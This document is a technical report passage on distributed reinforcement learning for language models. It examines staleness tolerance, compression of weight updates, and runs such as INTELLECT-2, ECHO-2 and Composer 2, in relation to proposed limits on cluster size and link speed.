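Later papers often cite Khatri and colleagues for recommending a staleness limit of about eight updates. In one part of their study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, they varied the maximum staleness for a model with 8 billion weights. Limits of four and eight worked equally well, and they adopted eight as their default, but they did not measure the limit beyond which training breaks down.

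The method also kept working throughout the largest run, which lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours. The results closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run. The standard setup had 80 accelerators, of which 64 generated rollouts and 16 trained the model.

The run resembles a slow-link run less closely than its eight-update limit implies. It used the PipelineRL method, so workers switched to new weights mid-rollout, as soon as the trainer finished them. The trainer paused only if it got eight updates ahead, so many tokens must have come from fresher policies than the limit required. On a slow link, staleness would stay near the limit all the time.

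In an older scheme from the same study, which is closer to that situation, workers generated one large batch with a fixed policy, and the trainer then took eight updates on it. The model approached a similar final pass rate but needed more compute. This suggests that steady staleness of up to eight updates makes training less efficient without greatly lowering the pass rate the model can reach.

### When longer delays break training

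Experiments show that no single number of updates between weight transfers is safe. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent new weights to the workers every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates (η, which sets the step size). They used plain GRPO, with its usual clipping and no further correction for staleness. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights gave identical results. The table gives the update at which the reward abruptly collapsed.

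| Updates between deliveries | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The product of the delivery interval and the learning rate separates the stable runs from the others. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. This makes sense because old rollouts do more harm the further the policy has moved since the workers generated them, and the policy moves further when each step is larger.

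If a developer's link doubles the interval between weight deliveries, halving the learning rate could therefore restore stability, but the model would learn more slowly. At the lowest rate, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that received new weights every 16 updates stayed stable for about 800 updates but improved more gradually than it had at higher rates. Formulas for transfer time miss this slowdown because the chips stay fully busy while each update achieves less.

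Short experiments can miss these collapses. At a given learning rate, every unstable run with the Llama models collapsed at the same update, whatever the interval, and some improved before they failed. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the collapse came at step 160, so a comparison that stopped after 100 steps, as DORA's did, would have missed it. Song and colleagues ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the 32-update runs with the larger Llama model gave the same collapse times.

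The boundary also depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues' training stayed stable for thousands of steps with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a staleness limit of eight, even though the product, 4 × 10⁻⁶, is on the unstable side for the Llama models. The team used a different form of clipping from plain GRPO, and its workers usually had fresher weights than the limit required, either of which could explain the difference.

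A staleness of eight, where workers receive new weights only every eight updates, can still make a run fail. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, compared a run with this schedule to one that differed only in sending workers new weights after every update. The run with new weights after every update held a test score of about 0.30, while the one with a staleness of eight climbed to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449.

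The remedy is to clip some tokens more tightly than others. In each batch, the trainer finds the tenth of the tokens whose probabilities have changed most since the workers generated them. It cuts the permitted change for these tokens to less than half the usual limit, but only in the direction that would move their probabilities further from the original values.

The best results came from combining this with a technique that makes the trainer reuse the workers' choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. With both, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights scored 35.8% on a mathematics competition when workers received new weights after every update, and 34.8% when they received them after every eight. Better algorithms can thus recover much of the performance lost to delay, so any staleness limit measured today is a poor guide to how much staleness developers will tolerate later.

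Delays can also harm training without making it collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that a higher staleness limit slowed learning early in training. It distinguishes weight updates made while a worker is generating a rollout from those made while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. The trainer can shorten the wait by taking rollouts sooner, but a long rollout becomes stale while it is being generated, however fast the link is.

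That is a particular problem for agents, whose tasks can last for hours. A rollout may use up most of the staleness allowance before any weights cross a slow link. The experiments in which long delays caused failures used mathematics and number puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how much more delay a long agent task could tolerate.

On-policy distillation may tolerate even less lag. In this kind of training, a small model writes answers and a larger teacher model assesses every token, so the small model learns from its own current mistakes. Li and colleagues state that such methods are sensitive to lag, and they tested this with a number puzzle by sending weights to the workers less and less often. Accuracy was about 64% with constant synchronisation and stayed within two percentage points of that when workers received weights at least every eight updates. It fell to 52.7% at every 16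 updates and 12% at every 62. They ran each setting once, and their model learned from rewards as well as from the teacher. The result supports a limit of around eight updates in that setup, but it is weak evidence that pure distillation is more sensitive to lag than ordinary RL.

### Why most weights look the same after a step

A developer who cannot tolerate more staleness can try to send less data. The best opportunity comes from the way computers round numbers.

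Trainers commonly keep two copies of the weights. The optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy, which the trainer rounds to BF16 for the next forward pass. Rollout workers receive only the rounded copy, so if a step changes a master weight too little to alter its rounded value, the trainer doesn't need to send that weight.

BF16 is a coarse format, with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. For a weight of 1/64, or 0.015625, the next value up is 0.015747. The rounded weight increases only when the master weight passes the midpoint between them, which is 0.000061 above the starting value, or 1/256 of the weight.

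Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the master weight moves by 0.000003, a twentieth of the way to the midpoint. In the worst case that Miahi and Belilovsky calculate, a step is ten times as large and covers only half the distance.

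The master copy keeps these small changes. After about twenty steps in the same direction, the weight passes the midpoint, its rounded value changes to 0.015747, and the trainer has to send it. Smaller weights reach a new rounded value sooner because BF16 values lie closer together near zero. A single ordinary step can change the rounded value of any weight below about 0.0008.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on mathematics problems for 400 steps, with four repeats. On average, about 99% of the weights kept the same BF16 value from one step to the next, and even in the worst steps more than 98% did. About 99% of the gradient entries were non-zero, so nearly every master weight changed, but few changed enough in one step to alter the BF16 value that the workers use.

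Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, compares each BF16 copy with the previous one and sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Each worker overwrites those weights and gets exactly the same model as if it had downloaded the whole file. In their 7-billion-parameter example, with 50 seconds of computing between transfers, the update shrinks from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the bandwidth needed to keep the chips 90% busy falls from about 20 Gbit/s to 0.2 Gbit/s. They also ran the method over the public internet, where it again reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 100.

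If the 32-billion-parameter example compressed equally well, the bandwidth it needs with five-minute steps would fall from 15 Gbit/s to 0.15 Gbit/s, which many household connections can provide. A worker still has to download the full model once before applying any updates, and it needs every later update in order.

Compression and staleness also work well together. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights up to eight steps apart, more than 98% were unchanged. An update covering eight steps might therefore be about twice the size of a one-step update, but the trainer would send it an eighth as often. Lower learning rates allow longer intervals between updates and leave more of the rounded weights unchanged.

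### How far the saving extends

PULSESync's 7-billion-parameter model is small, so its result might not hold for larger ones. *SparseRL-Sync* reports measurements for four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. In every model, at least 98% of the weights stayed the same at each update, starting with the first. The largest model had the highest share of unchanged weights, which soon passed 99.5%. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the share was between 99.3% and 99.4% for all five kinds of RL tested, including one in which the model acted as an agent.

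The trainer also has to send the position of every changed weight, so these figures do not translate directly into a hundredfold saving. If a value takes two bytes and its position four, changing 0.6% of the weights creates an update 1.8% as large as the model, a reduction of about 54 times. With the list compressed, the measured reduction is between 60 and 101 times, depending on the model. The process loses no information, and over 500 training steps the reward was almost indistinguishable from that of a run that sent the full weights.

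For a trillion-parameter model in BF16, the same range would turn a 2,000 GB file into an update of 20 to 33 GB, which a 1 Gbit/s link could deliver in less than five minutes. This extrapolates from a model two-thirds the size, but the measurements show no sign that the saving shrinks as models grow. Developers have begun to use the idea at scale, for instance in the coding model Composer 2.

In the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, 98% of the blocks of expert weights changed at least slightly in every one of ten successive updates. The trainer therefore can't rely on skipping whole blocks and has to check for unchanged weights one by one.

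The share of weights that change per update depends heavily on the number format. In the same 30-billion-parameter model, it was below 0.1% in an 8-bit format, about 0.6% in BF16 and over 99% in a 32-bit format. It was 2.4% in FP16, which has 16 bits like BF16 but distinguishes values more finely. Developers have been moving towards smaller formats to save memory and computing time, which also reduces this traffic.

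Higher learning rates would reduce the bandwidth saving, because more weights would cross a rounding boundary at each step. But developers can raise the rate only so far before training becomes unstable, which happened above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO experiments. A future method that remained stable with larger steps would need more bandwidth.

Their explanation also depends on how Adam limits the size of each step, and they caution that other optimisers may behave differently. Measurements on the 671-billion-parameter model show that updates remain small at that scale, but they include neither a comparison of optimisers nor a long agent task run to its end.

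### Sending gradients for adapters

The rounding effect almost disappears when developers train a LoRA adapter instead of the full model. In an adapter that Li and colleagues tested, about 61% of the values changed at every update, so sending only the changes reduced the data sent by only 16%. They trained adapters at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate in the PULSE experiments. By the 1/256 rule, one ordinary step at that rate can change any value smaller than about 0.08.

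The proposed alternative, HiLo, sends the gradient instead of the new weights. The trainer compresses the gradient to a few dominant patterns and uses the compressed gradient for its own update. Every worker receives the same compressed gradient and runs the same optimiser step, so its adapter matches the trainer's. The trainer stores whatever the compression left out and adds it to the next gradient.

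Each update uses an approximate gradient, so this method, unlike those based on rounding, changes what the model learns. Accuracy fell only slightly. When the trainer sent 1.6% of the adapter's data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 81.6% of a set of logic puzzles within four attempts, versus 83.2% with the full adapter. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on a number puzzle, versus 64.0% with the full adapter.

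HiLo saves time only when the link is very slow. At 62.5 Mbit/s per worker, it was about twice as fast as sending the full adapter, and 2.2 times as fast when generation and training overlapped. With no limit on the link, it was slightly slower because of its extra computation. A link of several gigabits per second carries the full adapter easily without compression. HiLo therefore matters mostly for workers on household-grade connections, and only when an adapter is enough for the task.

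Li and colleagues tested HiLo with four different optimisers, and it stayed within three percentage points of full synchronisation on the number puzzle with each. They have not yet tested it with ordinary GRPO, where the model learns from rewards alone. They also confirmed exact agreement between trainer and worker, but only on identical chips with identical software. A scattered fleet is likely to contain different chips, and if these round calculations differently, the workers' models could gradually drift away from the trainer's.

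### Reducing traffic between trainers

All these methods reduce the traffic from trainer to worker. A second method by Miahi and Belilovsky, PULSELoCo, reduces the traffic between trainers that jointly update one model.

It builds on DiLoCo, a low-communication method that lets trainers update their own copies of the model independently between exchanges. After eight steps, for example, each trainer computes the total change in its weights. The trainers then average these changes and apply the result to the shared model.

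PULSELoCo adds the rounding test. Each trainer sends only the parts of its movement that would change a weight's BF16 value, and it sends them as 32-bit numbers. It saves the rest and adds it to the next round's movement, so small movements in a consistent direction eventually become large enough to send.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each trainer's message from DiLoCo's 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, about 17 times less. Over eight steps, each trainer sent about 138 times less data than it would have by exchanging full gradients at every step. In experiments with four models on mathematics problems, the results matched DiLoCo's. Miahi and Belilovsky believe theirs is the first demonstration that DiLoCo-style training works for RL with language models.

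With the same 50 seconds of computing between transfers, the exchange between trainers still needs about 2.6 Gbit/s to keep them 90% busy, which is 13 times the bandwidth PULSESync needs to supply a rollout worker. A leased line between two buildings can easily carry that, at least for a model small enough that each trainer can hold all of it.

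## What runs across distant sites have shown

Runs across distant sites expose methods tested in data centres to erratic connections, mixed hardware and machines that drop out. INTELLECT-2, the first large demonstration, is good evidence that chips can stay busy and training can stay stable under these conditions, but it improved its model only slightly.

### INTELLECT-2 and its volunteers

Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-2 in May 2025, after two weeks of training. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. A single trusted cluster did all the training, while anyone with suitable hardware could volunteer to generate rollouts. (*ECHO-2* describes the training as spread across the contributors too, but Jaghouar and colleagues place it on "trusted centralized nodes".) The team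 thanks 18 contributors, most by online pseudonym, and some of the contributed machines were full H100 servers.

Each round began when the trainer sent its new weights to a set of relay servers. The volunteers' machines downloaded the file in pieces, starting before the relays had all of it. Each machine spread its requests over the relays according to their estimated speed, because the fastest relay would have slowed severely if every machine had chosen it. Once a machine had the whole file, it checked that its copy matched the trainer's and discarded it if it didn't. A machine with a matching copy then queried a central server to find which round still needed rollouts, generated some and uploaded them for checking.

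The checks were necessary because strangers generated the rollouts. A volunteer could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as the policy's, or by cutting answers short. Each worker therefore recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the real model and compared the fingerprints, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the rollouts. Validators also checked that each answer ended at a plausible point and that the worker had attempted its assigned problems instead of picking easy ones. A worker that failed paid a penalty and lost its place in the pool.

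Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. These safeguards deal with untrusted participants and have little to do with distance, so a developer that owned all its sites would have an easier task than Prime Intellect did.

Delivering the 62 GB of weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. That is one-fortieth of the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. The two main runs had target lengths of up to 4,000 and up to 10,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the timing of a round in each.

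| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| From the end of the broadcast to a full batch of checked rollouts | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Training on one batch | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

With shorter answers, a batch was ready 36 minutes after the trainer began sending out the weights that produced it. With longer answers, it took 43 minutes, or almost exactly two training rounds. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore set the staleness to two rounds, and they report that the trainer then spent very little time waiting. With a staleness of one round, the trainer would have been idle for roughly 14 minutes per round with shorter answers and 22 minutes with longer ones. These results support the slow-link condition, in which extra staleness makes up for a slow transfer.

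Each round contained eight optimiser steps, so a lag of two rounds meant that the policy had been updated at least 16 times since it generated the rollouts. The usual correction did not cover this gap, because the trainer calculated its importance ratios from the policy at the start of each round and not from the older policy that had generated them.

Jaghouar and colleagues had tested this kind of delay beforehand. With delays of up to four rounds, the reward followed the same path as in synchronous training. But the test used a model with 1.5 billion weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens, so it was weak evidence that the same would hold for a model twenty times as large writing much longer answers.

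The published figures for how the computing was divided are inconsistent. One passage gives the ratio of training to inference operations as 4.5×, which would mean the trainer did most of the work, but the rest of the sentence makes clear that the rollout workers did far more. A later passage gives the ratio as about 1 to 4. If the 4.5× is read as inference to training, the volunteers carried out about 82% of the operations by the first figure and about 80% by the second.

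### Small gains on a model that already had RL

INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B. That is a gain of less than one problem on average. It scored 0.1 points higher than QwQ-32B on the following year's competition and 1.7 points higher on a programming test. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, the score fell from 83.4% to 81.5%, probably because the training included no problems of this kind. The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, but the model did not learn to follow that setting reliably in the time available.

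The reward on the training problems did rise significantly, so the policy was learning from rollouts generated around the world. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains elsewhere to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive RL and had little left to gain from more. This explanation is plausible, and the same starting model would have limited a run in a single cluster just as much. It also means we cannot tell from INTELLECT-2 how large the gains from distributed RL might be.

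Instability is a second reason for caution. In the team's preliminary runs, the policy's output became less random at first, then more random after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. Limiting the size of each update delayed the instability but did not prevent it. The team linked the problem to model size and to QwQ's earlier RL, because smaller models stayed stable and another 32-billion-parameter model with the same origins lasted longer. Staleness is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but the team published no 32-billion-parameter run with fresh rollouts for comparison.

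### The same task with and without distance

*ECHO-2* reports nearly that comparison. Its developers trained QwQ-32B twice on INTELLECT-2's shorter-answer task, using eight H100s as the trainer each time. One run used Prime Intellect's software, with ten more H100s generating rollouts on the same local network. The other used ECHO-2, with 76 RTX 5090s (consumer graphics cards) generating rollouts over a wide-area network. The two runs' rewards stayed close for all 100 steps.

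The distributed run cost $1,826 and the local one $1,914. At the team's rental prices, both totals work out to about 37 hours, so distance doesn't seem to have slowed the work. The 4.6% saving came from renting cheaper chips. The result is encouraging for distributed RL at this size, but 100 steps is too few to rule out a later collapse, because the warning signs in Prime Intellect's preliminary runs appeared after about 150 steps.

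Neither the eight-H100 trainer nor any single graphics card would exceed MIRI's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents on its own.

*ECHO-2* reports large gains for its smaller models, evidence that INTELLECT-2 lacks. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, improved from 29.1% to 48.8% on AIME 2024 with remote rollouts and to 47.9% with everything in one place. Its average over five mathematics tests rose from 19.6% to 35.8% with remote rollouts and to 35.3% without them. On individual tests the two methods differed by as much as seven points, but neither was consistently ahead. The models had much more room to improve than QwQ-32B, partly because the team switched off chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before answering. The gains depended on the model and the tasks, and distance made little difference.

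Moving the rollouts elsewhere also halved the size of the central cluster. The local system ran generation and training on eight A100s, an older data-centre chip. ECHO-2 needed four for training, and each step took 8% to 9% longer. It reached the same accuracy for about a third less money, mostly because an RTX 5090 cost $0.35 an hour on a rental marketplace and an A100 cost $3.06 from Google. A developer who couldn't rent consumer cards at that price would save less, but would still need only half as many chips in the central cluster.

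The workers could download at no more than 100 Mbit/s, a common household speed. With staleness of up to six steps, results stayed within about 5% of synchronous training, but at eleven steps training became unstable. This agrees with the laboratory results for plain GRPO.

The team also made workers fail deliberately in a system of eight with no spare capacity. When one worker disappeared while generating, throughput fell by an eighth and recovered within four minutes. Losing a worker that was forwarding weights to others cut throughput by 16%, because the machines further along the chain had to keep using the old policy, and recovery took just over five minutes. In both cases the trainer's idle time rose by less than three percentage points. ECHO-2 normally keeps 10% more workers than it needs, which is enough to absorb a single failure. Its developers do not claim that it would survive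 losing half its workers at once.

### Generating data around the world

Generating synthetic data is easier to spread across sites than training, because the model never changes. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (July 2025) reported that contributors had generated four million reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that include the model's reasoning. In three days, 1,253 accelerators joined. At least 736 of them were H100s or H200s in eight-chip servers, so the effort relied heavily on data-centre hardware, though it also used many consumer cards.

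The contributors ran models of several sizes, the largest being an updated DeepSeek-R1. That model does not fit on one server with eight H100s, but the system could split it across two. Each server held some of the model's layers and passed its intermediate results to the next. To limit the delay, the system grouped machines that were near one another and similar in speed. A replica too large for one server can therefore run on several, at least when nobody is waiting for an individual answer.

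Verification again took little compute, about one twenty-fifth of what repeating the work would take. SYNTHETIC-2 shows that a loose group of contributors can produce training data with a very large model. How much the data would improve another model depends on the later training, which may well need a larger cluster than any contributor had.

### Composer 2 across two continents

The strongest example so far comes from Cursor, the maker of an AI programming tool. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued pretraining it, mostly on code. It then trained the model with RL on software tasks in simulated versions of its own product.

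According to Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training job used accelerators in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The ordinary processors ran the simulated software projects. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model to cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new model, so it needed no direct connection to the trainer.

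This works because RL changes few of the rounded weights at each step. The full model takes up about a terabyte, while the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the compressed changes as "a handful of gigabytes". In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with engineers from both companies, however, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks mentions a reduction of about 20 times, which would leave around 50 GB. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average of 20.3 gibibytes (22 GB) for a sample model of similar size, a saving of 98%. Including the occasional full copies that the system also sends, the saving over 50 steps was 94%.

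The disagreement hardly matters for an interconnect cap, because even 50 GB would take only 16 seconds to send at 25 Gbit/s, and Dzhulgakov says a training step takes five to fifteen minutes. Sending 22 GB every five minutes takes about 0.6 Gbit/s on average. In practice, he says, the changes usually reached the distant clusters in under a minute, and the workers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Workers could also switch to the new weights in the middle of a rollout, which helped keep the distant clusters from falling far behind the trainer.

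Composer 2 complicates the earlier estimate that rollout workers send back very little data. To keep training stable, its workers also reported which experts the model had used for every token, and the trainer reused those choices. Dzhulgakov describes the model as picking eight experts out of 384, and Kimi K2.5 does this in about 60 layers. At two bytes per choice, that is almost a kilobyte per token, more than 200 times the size of the text. Return traffic for the earlier 41-million-token batch would grow from 164 MB to about 39 GB, as large as a compressed weight update. A 25 Gbit/s link could still carry it in 13 seconds, but a household connection shared by many workers could not keep up as easily.

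Composer 2's training job also survived partial and complete outages of the rollout and simulation services. INTELLECT-2's workers could likewise join and leave, but Composer 2 handled failures in a commercial run, with a much larger model and tasks that each took many minutes.

Composer 2 scored considerably higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, with 61.3% compared with 36.0%. This placed Composer 2 between two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. On the public test Terminal-Bench, it scored 61.7%, up from 47.3% for Kimi K2.5. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, where Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on it in Cursor's own test and 73.0% in Moonshot's.

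RL accounts for only part of these gains, because continued pretraining also contributed. In a trial with a smaller model, Cursor found that more continued pretraining led to higher rewards in later RL. RL clearly helped too, since scores on CursorBench and on a separate set of problems rose steadily during Composer 2's RL stage. Cursor had no reason to repeat such an expensive run in a single data centre, so it is impossible to tell whether distance made the model worse. The run does show that a company can train a model close to the frontier while generating its rollouts on another continent.

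### How much hardware left the main cluster

Cursor did all of Composer 2's training on one cluster. Federico Cassano, who led the research, says in the Sequoia Capital interview, "We can't do a global training cluster". The company used four clusters in total, "very far away from each other". Fireworks AI, which sells distributed rollout generation and has a commercial interest in promoting it, also accepts that a trainer needs dense, tightly connected hardware.

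Cassano disagrees with Prime Intellect about how much work is left for the other clusters. He calls it a "myth" that RL needs far more computing for inference than for training, and blames inefficient open-source software. In theory, he says, a developer needs only one accelerator for rollouts for every three used in training, which matches the 6N to 2N ratio in the formulas above. By his figures, a quarter of the hardware could be outside the main cluster, whereas in INTELLECT-2 at least 80% of the operations took place outside it.

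Inefficient software cannot explain the whole difference, because Prime Intellect's figure counts operations, not chip time. Prime Intellect discarded many rollouts that taught the model nothing, whereas Cassano's ratio assumes that the trainer uses every token and that the rollout chips run at full efficiency. Like Prime Intellect, Fireworks has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells software that makes inference efficient. Dzhulgakov himself says that a large RL cluster is conventionally split into one-third for training and two-thirds for inference.

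A developer who would otherwise need 10,000 accelerators in one place still needs 7,500 there if a quarter of the hardware can go elsewhere, but only 2,000 if 80% can. Both numbers are far above MIRI's limit, but the difference could determine whether a limit as high as the one in the Biden order applied to a run.

Cursor spread its rollouts out because it could not easily get a bigger cluster. Dzhulgakov says that one twice the size would have been significantly harder to find. At quiet times, the company also borrowed chips that were serving the previous Composer to its customers. Nan Jiang described the same problem at a 2026 AI Engineer conference. A developer who wants everything in one place has to find enough accelerators in the same region, with fast links, all available at once. Each condition is manageable alone, but together they rule out much of the capacity on the market. A legal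 limit on clusters would deliberately create a similar shortage, so Cursor's response is relevant to such a limit.

Rollout workers in a second data centre can still have a fast link to the trainer. *TensorHub* (2026), which describes a system for moving weights, tests a trainer in one data centre with rollout workers in another, a setup it says reflects production use. Each machine had a 200 Gbit/s connection, eight times MIRI's threshold, and a training step took only 68 seconds. The first rollout replica waited 2.5 seconds for its weights, and the others could then copy them locally. A bandwidth test would treat the two sites as one cluster. Capping the bandwidth between them would slow the system, but it might still be practical with longer steps or compressed updates.

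### When developers can get a single cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in one cluster and released it in November 2025. That July, when it released SYNTHETIC-2, the company had announced that the data would serve its "next distributed RL run" and predicted leading reasoning models "trained in a globally-distributed fashion". Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes 512 H200s in 64 connected servers, which the company used for two months for both RL and an earlier stage of training on worked examples.

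The model has 106 billion weights and uses 12 billion per token. The technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), claims the best performance for the model's size on tests of mathematics, programming, science and reasoning. The result is much stronger than INTELLECT-2's, but the two runs differ in base model, data, tasks and amount of computing, so comparing them shows nothing about the effect of distance.

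Prime Intellect had more reason than most companies to avoid a single cluster, so its choice of one still suggests that a cluster was easier, faster or cheaper for this project. Many of the tasks required the model to run code, and the company rebuilt its code-execution system to start thousands of isolated test environments quickly. Coordinating that among volunteers would have been much harder than sending them mathematics problems.

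But the choice of a single cluster does not imply that a distributed run would have failed. No law stopped Prime Intellect from renting 512 H200s, so it had no need to accept even a small loss of efficiency. INTELLECT-3 also kept INTELLECT-2's asynchronous design, which makes it possible to use several sites. The run shows what a developer prefers when it is free to use a single cluster, but a limit's effectiveness depends on how much worse the alternatives are.

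Cursor, too, turned to a giant cluster once it could, announcing that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would use Colossus, the data-centre complex built by Elon Musk's xAI. *Composer 2.5* describes plans to train a much larger model there from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Training from scratch includes pretraining, which benefits from fast links, so the plan is weak evidence of where Cursor would put its rollouts if it had to choose for RL alone.

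Public figures for the largest RL runs documented since then describe their size more than their layout. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Reflection, another AI developer, pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, then used about 10,500 for four weeks of RL and generated more than 100 million rollouts. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (4 December 2026) describes RL for a model with 3 trillion weights on a cluster of around 10,000 accelerators. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits a supercluster designed to draw a gigawatt with making Meta's Muse models possible.

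These runs are evidence that leading developers still build and use very large clusters, but they do not show whether the rollouts could have run elsewhere. Composer 2 remains the best-documented case of a near-frontier model trained with rollouts from distant sites, but it is one run by one company, and its large trainer was in a single cluster.

### The runs compared

In all four RL projects in the table, the trainer stayed at one site. The link speed given for Composer 2 is an estimate of the average needed to deliver 22 GB every five minutes, and its actual connections were probably faster.

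| Run | Weights in the model | Sites | Link speed | Staleness | Work done at distant sites | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | One training cluster and volunteers worldwide | About 0.6 Gbit/s | Two rounds of eight optimiser steps | Rollouts | AIME 2024 up from 76.6% to 78.8%; IFEval down from 83.4% to 81.5% |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | Several models, the largest with 671 billion | 1,253 accelerators worldwide | Varied by contributor | None, because the models were fixed | Data generation | Four million reasoning traces |
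| ECHO-2 | 4 to 32 billion | One training site and remote consumer cards | 0.1 Gbit/s per worker in the smaller tests | Stable up to six steps, unstable at eleven | Rollouts | 8-billion model up from 29.1% to 48.8% on AIME 2024, at about a third less cost than in one place |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Three or four clusters, with rollouts in the US and Europe | About 0.6 Gbit/s needed | A few steps, with new weights arriving within minutes | Rollouts | CursorBench up from 36.0% to 61.3%, partly through continued pretraining |
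| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | One cluster of 512 H200s | InfiniBand | A few steps | None | Best results for its size, according to its developer |

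## Which parts of the work still need fast links

All of these RL runs used fast links for part of the work. Each kept its trainer in one cluster. A copy of a model as large as Composer 2 takes up several chips, which exchange data for every token. Each model also needed pretraining before RL could begin. These are the best reasons to expect that limits on cluster size and link speed would still hold a developer back.

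### How many chips one copy needs

In Kimi K2.5, the mixture-of-experts model from which Cursor built Composer 2, each layer has 384 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. This keeps the computation per token low, but the next token may use any of the experts, so all of the model's trillion weights have to be in fast memory.

The number of chips this takes depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. Nvidia's 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight, because it adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every sixteen weights.

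| Storage per weight | Size of a trillion weights | H100s needed to hold them | Memory left over on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 280 GB |
| 4.5 bits | About 560 GB | 8 | About 720 GB |

The leftover memory has to hold a record of every earlier token while the model generates text. For Kimi K2.5 this record takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so a rollout of 32,000 tokens needs 2.2 GB. With 8-bit weights, sixteen H100s could run about 125 such rollouts at once.

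Agent rollouts need more memory because their inputs are long. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions in which the median request had 88,000 input tokens. At that length, the same sixteen chips could handle about 45 rollouts at once. Each rollout would take more chip time, because fewer rollouts would share each read of the weights from memory.

A trillion-weight model therefore fits within MIRI's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, but larger models may not. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,575 GB at 4.5 bits each. That is slightly more than a server with eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100, can hold, and it would take twenty H100s. Quilici and colleagues think Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is in the same size range.

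Newer chips loosen this constraint. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. That is 3.6 times as much as an H100 has, but the B300 has only about two and a half times the 16-bit computing power. A limit that counts only computing power therefore allows larger models as chips improve. A memory test, such as the one MIRI has added, addresses this.

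### Splitting a copy by experts or by layers

The link speed a copy needs depends on how the developer divides it across chips. Under expert parallelism, each chip holds some of the experts. At every layer, a chip sends each token to the chips that hold that token's eight experts, and they send back the results. In *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis counts roughly 120 of these exchanges for one pass through the model.

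Inside the model, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers. If the chips send each number as one byte and return it as two, a token can generate up to

60 layers × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 10 MB

of traffic. A 25 Gbit/s link could carry that for only about 300 tokens a second, while each chip in SemiAnalysis's tests often processed several thousand. Distance would be worse still. With a delay of 10 milliseconds per exchange, 120 exchanges would take 1.2 seconds per token, and a rollout of 32,000 tokens would take almost 11 hours.

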